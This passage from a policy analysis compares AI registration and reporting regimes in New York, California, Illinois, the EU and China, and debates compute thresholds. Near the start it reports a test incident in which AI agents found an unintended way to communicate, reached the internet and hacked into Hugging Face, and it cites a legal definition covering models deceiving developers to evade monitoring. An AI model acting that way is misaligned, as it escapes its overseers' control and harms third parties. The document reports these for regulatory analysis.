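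The laws define an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. The laws define this as a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

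This could leave out events like one in July 2026, described in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of them running an unreleased research model. The agents found an unintended way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An intrusion like this that injures nobody and causes limited damage is reportable only if the agents also deceived their developer in the way the definition describes. Lawyers could dispute whether they did, and whether the test was designed to provoke the behaviour. Officials might learn more about such an intrusion from the next quarterly summary than from an incident report.

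### Audits, and who reads the filings

Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking what companies say. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Illinois law the first to require independent safety audits. Under the engrossed bill, from January 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor each year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

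The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, and assesses its internal controls. An audit should expose a company that promises tests but doesn't run them. It is less likely to show that the promised tests were too weak, because the company writes its own framework. Under the bill, the state receives a redacted copy of the report, so an auditor may know more about a developer than the officials who oversee it.

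Illinois's requirement for public frameworks also begins in 2028. A smaller provision requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. This may help anyone comparing companies, because researchers could collect the results automatically even if the tests differed.

In California the filings go to the Office of Emergency Services. In Illinois they go to the emergency management agency, and the attorney general also receives incident reports. Neither agency specialises in AI. New York created an office for the purpose, but it announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, only on September 21, 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit and began hiring for it.

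The public will see the frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. Each state is to publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are only a few large developers and the definition of an incident is narrow, officials may find it hard to describe an incident without identifying the company.

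California's penalties reach $1 million per violation. Illinois's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Registering the model in Europe

The EU's rule for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations applies regardless of the developer's revenue. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The second condition allows for notice before the model meets the threshold. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that developers have to allocate computing power in advance.

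The EU AI Act does not always require early notification. The duty falls on providers, meaning those who put a model on the EU market, so a company that trains a model purely for its own use elsewhere has no duty to notify. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers could argue from that exclusion that providers need not report an unfinished model, although the wording of Article 52 supports the opposite reading.

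The notification must include enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. The provider may add arguments that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model without being notified of it. Because the Act treats compute only as grounds for presuming systemic risk, officials and developers can both depart from the threshold when they know more about the model.

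Beyond the notification, providers must keep technical documentation on the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also evaluate models that pose systemic risk and report serious incidents. The AI Office can therefore reconstruct a training run afterwards in more detail than any of the three states can under their current rules, but only if it requests the documentation.

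Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, which is 300 times New York's limit for a first violation. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission's records of older models may be incomplete until then.

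The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission had not published the list by the end of 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since. The list would show outsiders how many models officials consider to pose systemic risk and who makes them.

### Filing algorithms and services in China

China's rules apply, regardless of compute, to services offered to the public that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. Since March 2022, a company has had to file its recommendation algorithms and similar software with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching such a service. It must supply its name, the type of algorithm, where the algorithm is used and a report assessing its own risks.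 The regulator publishes a list of the filed algorithms with their registration numbers.

Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023. They require a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. Regulators have used them to build a separate process that companies must complete before opening a service to the public. Local officials review the application first, and then it goes to the national regulator. A company that builds its product on a model someone else has already filed can use a simpler local registration.

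Unlike the American states, China has a common test. Its cybersecurity standards committee told companies in a 2024 document to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. When companies sample at least 1,000 of these, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. This lets officials compare services in a way that American filings do not. But much of the test concerns political and other prohibited content, so a model could pass comfortably and still be dangerous if someone used it to plan a cyberattack.

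China is also the only one of the five to have published sizeable counts of filings. Its regulator had recorded 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These are counts of products on the market, so a single developer may account for several, and models that companies use only internally are not included.

A company that breaks the algorithm rules can face a warning, an order to correct the problem and, in more serious cases, a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Regulators can also suspend a service, which matters much more to its owner than such a small fine. Officials can use the generative AI filing to keep a product off the market, so it works partly as a licence.

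### The five regimes compared

| | New York | California | Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What officials register | Companies | Nothing; they collect reports | Companies | Models | Algorithms and AI services |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; only those with revenue above $500 million register | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties need revenue above $500 million | As in New York | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Providers of public services that can influence opinion |
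| Main trigger | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Release of a model, internal risk assessment or incident | As in New York | Meeting the threshold, or knowing that a model will | Offering a service to the public |
| What they submit | Ownership and contacts; internal-risk summaries; incident reports | Internal-risk summaries; incident reports | Disclosure statement; internal-risk summaries; incident reports; audits | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; documentation on request | Description of the algorithm; security assessment |
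| When | Every two years; every three months; within 72 hours of an incident | Every three months; within 15 days of an incident | Every three months; within 72 hours of an incident; yearly audits from 2028 | Within two weeks | Algorithms within ten working days of launch; generative AI services before launch |
| Who reads it | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Commission's AI Office | Cyberspace Administration and local offices |
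| What the public sees | List of companies, frameworks, transparency reports | Frameworks, transparency reports | Transparency reports; frameworks and redacted audits from 2028 | List of models, once published | Lists of algorithms and services |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fines up to 100,000 yuan; suspension |
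| Notice of a training run | No | No | No | Possible, through notice of the model | No |

Suppose a company already on New York's and Illinois's registers begins a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations on August 1, 2027, starts using the model internally in September, and releases it in December. Under BIS's abandoned rule, the company would have had to report the planned run in April.

None of the three states would receive notice of the run. If the company assessed the risks of using the model internally, it might send all three a summary in the autumn. It would publish a transparency report by the time it released the model in December. If it intended to sell the model in Europe, it would have to notify the European Commission by mid-August at the latest, because it would know on the first day that the run would pass 10^25 operations. Chinese officials would hear about the model only if someone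 applied to offer it to the public in China.

### Sharing reports between states

The other 47 states have no frontier law like these three. Narayan proposes that New York share its confidential reports with them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Because DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, this would be more natural for New York than for a state whose reports go to an emergency agency.

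New York's statute seems to allow DIGIT to share reports with other states. DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, after considering factors such as an incident's severity and the need for coordination. California's law is narrower. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the permitted recipients of incident reports as the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, which doesn't clearly include other states' agencies. Illinois has a similar list.

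California and Illinois would gain the least because the same developers must already report the same incidents to them. California might hear of an incident up to 12 days sooner. A state without its own law would gain much more, especially if an incident affected its hospitals or power companies.

Confidentiality could be an obstacle to sharing reports with other states. New York's public-records law still exempts a report after New York shares it, but the state that receives the copy would normally apply its own law. If that law has no matching exemption, the state might have to release the report to anyone who asked. New York could avoid this by sharing only with states that can promise secrecy, but those may not be the states that most need the information.

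### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. Spangler notes that in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws in court if they conflict with federal policy. Some members of Congress instead want to replace the states' frontier AI laws with a federal one.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those the states require, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A month-long violation could therefore cost up to $30 million, while New York limits the penalty for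 a first violation to $1 million.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new national standards. The effect on the two company registers is hard to predict, because the draft would leave alone state laws on the use or deployment of models, while New York forbids an unregistered company to develop, deploy or operate one. A court might strike out the ban on development and keep the rest.

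Supporters of the draft argue that the federal government can run such a system better than individual states. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new dangers. His objection applies especially to reporting rules, which legislators will probably need to revise as they learn which information is useful. Illinois, for example, added audits to California's model within a year.

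In September, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford presented a narrower, bipartisan bill. It would have the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

Neither proposal has become law. Obernolte and Trahan released theirs for comment before formally introducing it. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. New York and Illinois should have begun registering companies by that date.

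## Does training compute pick out the models that pose risks?

All of these laws except China's use training compute to decide which developers or models they cover, so what officials can learn from them depends on how closely compute corresponds to danger. Researchers disagreed about that in 2024, and companies have since changed how they build their models.

### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence of compute as a way to identify risky models, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, and that models with lower loss tend to be more capable. They also argue that more capable models can do more harm in the wrong hands, and that their failures matter more because people rely on them more.

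The first link is the strongest, and researchers have described it in formulas called scaling laws. The other two are weaker. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks. Harm also depends on how many people want to cause it and how well society can defend itself, and training compute measures neither. Heim and Koessler accepted these limits and called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

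Heim and Koessler preferred training compute because developers know it in advance, outsiders can check it, and it tracks cost. They estimated that computing would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $7 million for one of 10^25, assuming cheap rental of processors, so most small developers would never come near either threshold. A developer that used less compute to avoid the rule would get a weaker model from the same methods. Heim and Koessler wanted compute to serve only as a first filter. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify officials and test the model, and the test results would then determine which safeguards it needed.

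The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued the opposite in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker therefore called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism lacked nuance about what thresholds were for.

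Both sides thought compute was only loosely linked to risk, and they disagreed mainly about how quickly that link might weaken. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual, which would let regulators adjust. Hooker expected a compute threshold fixed in law to go out of date quickly. Hooker's prediction was more accurate. In September 2024, within two months of the last revisions to both papers, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models at mathematics and programming, and the improvement did not come from a much larger training run.

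### Better algorithms and better data

Even without a change of that kind, a fixed threshold loses its meaning as developers learn to do more with each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year, then:

compute needed later = compute needed now ÷ (yearly factor)^years

If the compute needed to match a model falls by a factor of three each year, then two years later, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. That is far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. About five weeks after that, a matching run would fall below the European threshold too.

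The threefold figure comes from earlier work by Epoch AI. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) explains that it describes how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss has fallen, and that it excludes improvements in post-training. The essay's guess for the overall figure was closer to 4.5. Anson Ho reviewed the available estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). His best guess was about tenfold a year for all training, and he thought it 80% likely that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold.

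| Yearly factor | Compute to match a 10^26 model after two years | Time until a run of 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Ho's range) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 (earlier assumption) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 (Ho's best guess) | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50 (high end of Ho's range) | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The best guess is that setting the threshold ten times lower, as the EU did, adds one year before a model with a given ability can be trained with less compute than the threshold. The cost of training falls even faster than the compute needed, because processors also improve. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years. Combined with the fall in compute, that would bring the cost of matching their $70 million model down to about $360,000 after two years, which many small companies could afford.

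MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher range, 16-fold to 60-fold per year. It tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute. This is close to what a regulator needs to know, since the worry is about the first small developer to catch up.

Developers with small budgets may catch up more slowly because some innovations help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

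Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, and they left out training after pretraining and anything companies keep secret, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. It does show that two runs with identical compute could produce very different models because one developer chose its data better.

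### Dangerous abilities for little compute

A compute threshold can miss dangerous modified versions of a model, because modifying a finished model takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is under 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's refusals to help with weapons. Lowering the threshold enough to include modified copies would also bring in many harmless customised models. A better remedy is for developers to try the same modifications during testing, as Heim and Koessler recommend, so that the original model's registry entry records what it could become.

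Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger one's outputs, also greatly reduces the training compute needed. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, but that adds little to the student's total. If a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, that takes 8 × 10^23 operations, or 8% of the EU's threshold. On the most natural reading, the far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher doesn't count towards the student's total. A registry could at least ask developers which models generated their training data.

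Reasoning models like o1 also weaken the link between training compute and ability. They do better when they have longer to think, so part of their ability comes from compute used after training, to answer questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to o1-mini, a small version of o1, which outperformed many frontier models in programming and mathematics. Researchers at Microsoft published an estimate that it had 100 billion parameters. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a typical figure for leading models at the time, the usual formula gives 9 × 10^24 operations of pre-training, below every threshold for general-purpose models.

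Adding the compute used after pre-training would not have changed the total much. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, observers in 2025 thought post-training took up only 10% to 20% of the compute in a model's training. But Heim and Koessler estimated that later improvements to a model could be equivalent to as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Counting post-training compute, as New York's law does, therefore misses most of the effect of these improvements. The registry could capture more of that effect by asking for test results at several levels of thinking time. Requiring reports on large computing clusters, as Biden's order did, would also help, because the machines that train a model can run thousands of copies of it.

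Biological models need a separate rule. A model trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences can help someone design a pathogen while being too specialised to count as general-purpose, and it needs much less compute than a chatbot. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run at the 10^23 threshold in Biden's order costs about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford, so this threshold does not exempt small developers. The three state laws have only the 10^26 threshold and would miss these models. Danger can also come from combining models whose separate registry entries would not look especially alarming. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that pairs a powerful agent, from which it has removed dangerous biological knowledge, with a much weaker model that still has it.

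Finally, a developer can arrange its runs to stay under the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that a smaller run makes a weaker model. That holds for a company that would otherwise go far above the threshold, but a company planning a run just above it gives up very little. They report that the compute in leading runs grew about fourfold a year, and at that pace a developer that stops 5% short loses roughly two weeks of growth. Developers could also split a run. One company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sell the weights to another, which could continue for 6 × 10^25 more. The model would count as passing 10^26 only if the law adds the two runs together and the buyer knows how much compute the seller used.

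Even an honest developer may not know which operations to count. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask what would happen if models kept learning after release, since their compute totals would then keep rising. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

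### Does pre-training still matter?

By early 2025, some researchers thought the basis for compute thresholds was disappearing. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that the leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs, perhaps because they were running short of good text. Caputo argued that pre-training had been a convenient bottleneck for governments because it needed scarce chips and power, only a few companies could afford it, and its results were roughly predictable. If companies turned to other methods, more of them might reach the frontier, in more varied ways, and officials could no longer find them by looking for the largest runs.

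Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, because the company had focused on post-training a smaller model. A registry sorted by compute would have ranked GPT-5, the newer flagship, below GPT-4.5. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models.

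In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pre-training loss, which made the earlier shift away from pre-training much clearer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful answers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A measure of pre-training would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

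But the same record shows pre-training improving again in 2026, and quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

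What this means for thresholds depends on the cause. If OpenAI found much more efficient methods, its rivals may soon produce similar models with much less compute, and the thresholds will become outdated sooner than the table above suggests. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), suggests instead in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with larger runs. If so, a good part of the improvement still came from compute, and a threshold would easily pick out the new models. Every registry proposal would collect compute figures for each run, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

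The measurement is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though he thinks this unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Two broad capability indexes show no matching break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a later METR note. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use long answers.

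Caputo's warning therefore needs amending. Pre-training has become important again, but other methods now also contribute to capabilities, and the balance can shift within a year. Large runs are still a good sign of who is at the frontier, but it is no longer safe to assume that a model trained in a modest run has modest capabilities.

### How many models will cross the thresholds

Some capable models fall below the thresholds, and a growing number of ordinary ones will exceed them. In September 2024, federal officials said that virtually every model in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives middle projections of 81 models above that threshold and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that the number of models crossing the thresholds each year will rise.

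The forecast may prove too high because it dates from April 2025, before GPT-5 showed that a leading company could make progress with a smaller training run. The revival of pre-training in 2026 makes that less likely. The number of models above the thresholds will probably keep rising as long as computing gets cheaper and the thresholds stay the same.

By 2028, a model trained with 10^26 operations could qualify for a registry and still be well behind the frontier. Legislators could raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that they can't say in general which way a threshold should move. It depends on whether officials want to track the most advanced models or all models that reach a fixed level of danger. Officials could track the most advanced models by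 setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest known run, which would keep the list short. If they wanted to track a fixed level of danger, they would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the list would grow until it was unmanageable.

### Other ways to decide who must file

The obvious alternative is to test models directly for dangerous abilities and require developers to register any that show, say, expert hacking skill. The June 2026 order does this for cyber ability, and the European Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities. Testing first is circular for a registry, because officials want the entries partly to find out which models are dangerous. It also delays registration, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers who have to register only after finding a dangerous ability have a reason not to look for one.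 Government testers can reduce that incentive, but they first have to know which models to ask for.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pre-training loss as a shared measure for deciding when companies should slow down. Unlike compute, it would take account of better algorithms and data. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published its own figures, but pointed out that reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worried that a limit on pre-training would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning. Loss figures are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. A legal threshold would need a common test set, which developers would have to keep out of their training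 data.

The number of users is easy to understand and gives some indication of how far a failure would spread. The EU already applies special duties to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. But a model has no users until its release, and may never have any if the company keeps it for internal use.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies instead of classifying models. Their sample law applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) also favors covering companies because they adjust their models almost weekly, which makes it increasingly hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. Companies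 are easier to identify than models and change more slowly.

Under this approach, a covered developer would regularly report any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any model it was training, storing or using, however little compute the model took. This would have covered o1-mini, a distilled model or a small biological model, provided a large company made it. The developer would also have to report on matters that aren't specific to any model, such as how it protects its research secrets.

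A spending test works least well for small developers. If someone can match a frontier model for $360,000 two years later, a $1 billion threshold will never cover them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. A company might also divide its spending among affiliates, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be obvious in such a small industry, and courts already have ways to treat related firms as one. Revenue is easier to verify than research spending, but a revenue threshold like New York's exempts a well-funded laboratory with few sales.

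Legislators can decide separately who has to file and what they file. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach doesn't require entries with as little detail as New York's. A law could select companies by spending and require each to list all its large training runs, plus any smaller model that scored high on a test of dangerous abilities. That would keep the figures that make entries comparable and cover most of the big companies' small models that a compute threshold misses. To cover dangerous models built elsewhere, the law would still need something like the 10^23 threshold for biology.

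### Missing a dangerous model and listing a harmless one

A threshold can fail by leaving out a dangerous model or by including a harmless one. If a licensing system includes a harmless model, the developer may have to wait months for permission, or never get it, and the public loses a useful product. If a registry includes one, the developer only has to complete some paperwork. Heim and Koessler argue that, as a general rule, a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and stricter duties call for a higher threshold. A registry can therefore use a lower threshold than a licensing system.

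Too many entries would be a burden, mainly for the officials who read them. With the twice-yearly updates that McKernon and colleagues proposed, 165 models would mean 330 filings a year, compared with 20 to 40 for a list of 10 to 20 models. An office with a handful of staff would struggle to question many of those 330. It could ask most developers for a one-page entry and save detailed questions for models that looked unusual. Entries for harmless models would also have some use, because officials need to know what typical models look like to spot unusual ones.

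A missing model damages a registry more than an unnecessary entry does, because officials can ignore the entry but can't question a developer they have never heard of. A compute threshold systematically leaves out efficient, distilled, specialised and modified models, so a registry based on it would make danger look more concentrated in a few large companies than it is. Adding more large models would not correct this bias.

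## What could the entries, taken together, tell a government?

Officials could learn something from a registry's entries as a set, even though a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models and officials won't be able to tell from any one entry whether that model will do harm. A motor insurer can use its records to estimate how many of its customers will crash next year, and whether young drivers crash more often than old ones, without knowing which customers will crash.

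A government could not calculate a reliable accident rate from a registry of frontier runs, as an insurer can from its many customers and crashes. The registry might have only a few dozen entries, and the disasters that worry governments most have not happened. But officials could use it to count what exists, measure how fast that is changing and find out what nobody has tested, without needing a theory of which model is dangerous.

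Some mistakes also matter less in a set of entries than in a single one. A developer that misstates its training compute by 10% may end up on the wrong side of a threshold, but the same mistake hardly affects a two-year trend. But mistakes that every developer makes don't cancel out. If all the companies use the same weak test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a registry full of reassuring results will mislead its readers.

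### Six invented training runs

Suppose a registry covers training runs above 10^26 operations, and three developers have made six entries by month 21. The companies and figures below are invented. The score comes from a test of general ability that all three must use, though no American law now requires developers to use a common test.

| Run | Developer | Run ends | Model released | Training compute (FLOP) | Weights | Score | Biological misuse tested | Cyber misuse tested |
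|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | Month 0 | Month 4 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Closed | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Birch | Month 5 | Month 8 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Closed | 67 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Alder | Month 12 | In-house only | 4.5 × 10^26 | Closed | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Cedar | Month 13 | Month 14 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Open | 61 | No | No |
| 5 | Cedar | Month 20 | Month 21 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Open | 68 | No | Yes |
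| 6 | Birch | Month 24 (planned) | Undecided | 1.5 × 10^27 | Closed | None yet | Not yet | Not yet |

To find how fast the largest run is growing, officials would compare the first run with Birch's planned one:

yearly growth = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(12 ÷ months between them)

(1.5 × 10^27 ÷ 1.2 × 10^26)^(12 ÷ 24) = 12.5^0.5 ≈ 3.5

The size of the largest run is growing about 3.5-fold a year. If both figures were wrong by 10% in opposite directions, the growth rate would still be between 3.2 and 3.9. An outsider who knew only about released models would compare run 1, released in month 4, with run 5, released in month 21, and get growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The estimates differ so much because Alder has kept its biggest model in-house and Birch hasn't trained its own yet. If companies released every model promptly, the two estimates would be close.

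The entries also show how concentrated the work is among developers. Birch accounts for 18% of the compute in the five finished runs, and its share rises to 65% when its planned run is included. Officials who could question only one company closely in the coming months would have a good reason to choose Birch.

A government can use the delay before open-weight models match closed ones to estimate how long it has to prepare before anyone can download a given ability. Run 4 produced the first open model to match run 1's, and Cedar released it 14 months after run 1 ended. Run 5's model matched run 2's after 16 months, so the average delay is 15 months. An outsider would have to measure from the closed models' release dates, which gives an average of only 11.5 months.

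No open model has yet matched run 3, which ended in month 12. If the 15-month delay holds, one will match it around month 27, six months after officials look at the registry. Two past delays are weak evidence for a forecast, and Cedar could speed up. But outsiders have no reason to expect a match at all, because they don't know that run 3 exists. McKernon and colleagues had this kind of use in mind when they argued that a registry would improve forecasts of when AI is likely to have large effects on society, partly by supplying data for scaling laws.

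Of the five finished models, developers tested three for biological misuse and four for cyber misuse. Alder and Birch tested all their closed models for both, but Cedar tested neither of its open models for biological misuse, even though anyone can modify them. Officials couldn't tell whether other open developers also skip this testing, because Cedar is the only one on the list, but they would know to contact Cedar about it.

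### What the entries leave out

Two of these models could have identical entries but very different effects. Office workers might use one to write emails while a few thousand copies of the other ran as agents with access to company servers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that frontier systems get their capabilities from the model, the software around it (scaffolding) and computing power together. A run's entry describes the model well but covers only part of the computing power and hardly any of the scaffolding.

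How people use a model is even harder to discover. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no company that had made its records of users' conversations widely available, even in a form that protected privacy. These records would help researchers study harm across whole sectors, such as education or banking. For open models, there may be no central record to share, because people run them on their own machines.

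Harm also depends on things no AI developer knows, such as how well a hospital protects its network. A registry might record hacking test results for four of five models, but a government would need reports from victims, police and insurers to learn whether attacks had increased. The entries would also omit models under the threshold. If a smaller developer had matched run 1 earlier with a distilled model, Cedar's catch-up time might look longer than it was.

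### What is already public

Governments can already estimate the growth of training compute fairly well from Epoch AI's public database of notable models. Epoch AI calculated that the compute used to produce these models had been rising about 4.5-fold a year since the end of 2020, a figure that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) cited in a submission to the White House. At that rate, compute grows a thousandfold in about four and a half years. A registry would add little if it only repeated this calculation.

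But Epoch AI can record only what developers publish or what it can estimate from clues, and companies have been publishing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), co-written by Rishi Bommasani, one of the three researchers behind the October 2023 claim, scored developers on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. A registry would require developers to report training data and compute.

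Scores varied widely around the average. According to Stanford University (2025), the best companies scored around 75, a middle group around 35 and the worst around 15. IBM scored highest. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) updated its 100 indicators, made several of them stricter than the previous year's, and scored some of its 13 companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, but an average of 40 is still low, and the spread of scores suggests that disclosure depends mainly on each company's preference.

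The best public source on testing is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model and what it found. An official could fill in the last two columns of the invented table from system cards, at least for runs 1 and 2. This would be harder for Cedar's models, because if a card doesn't mention biological misuse, Cedar might have run no test or might have run one and left it out. A registry form with a compulsory "not tested" box would settle that. Run 3 would have no card, since Alder hasn't released the model.

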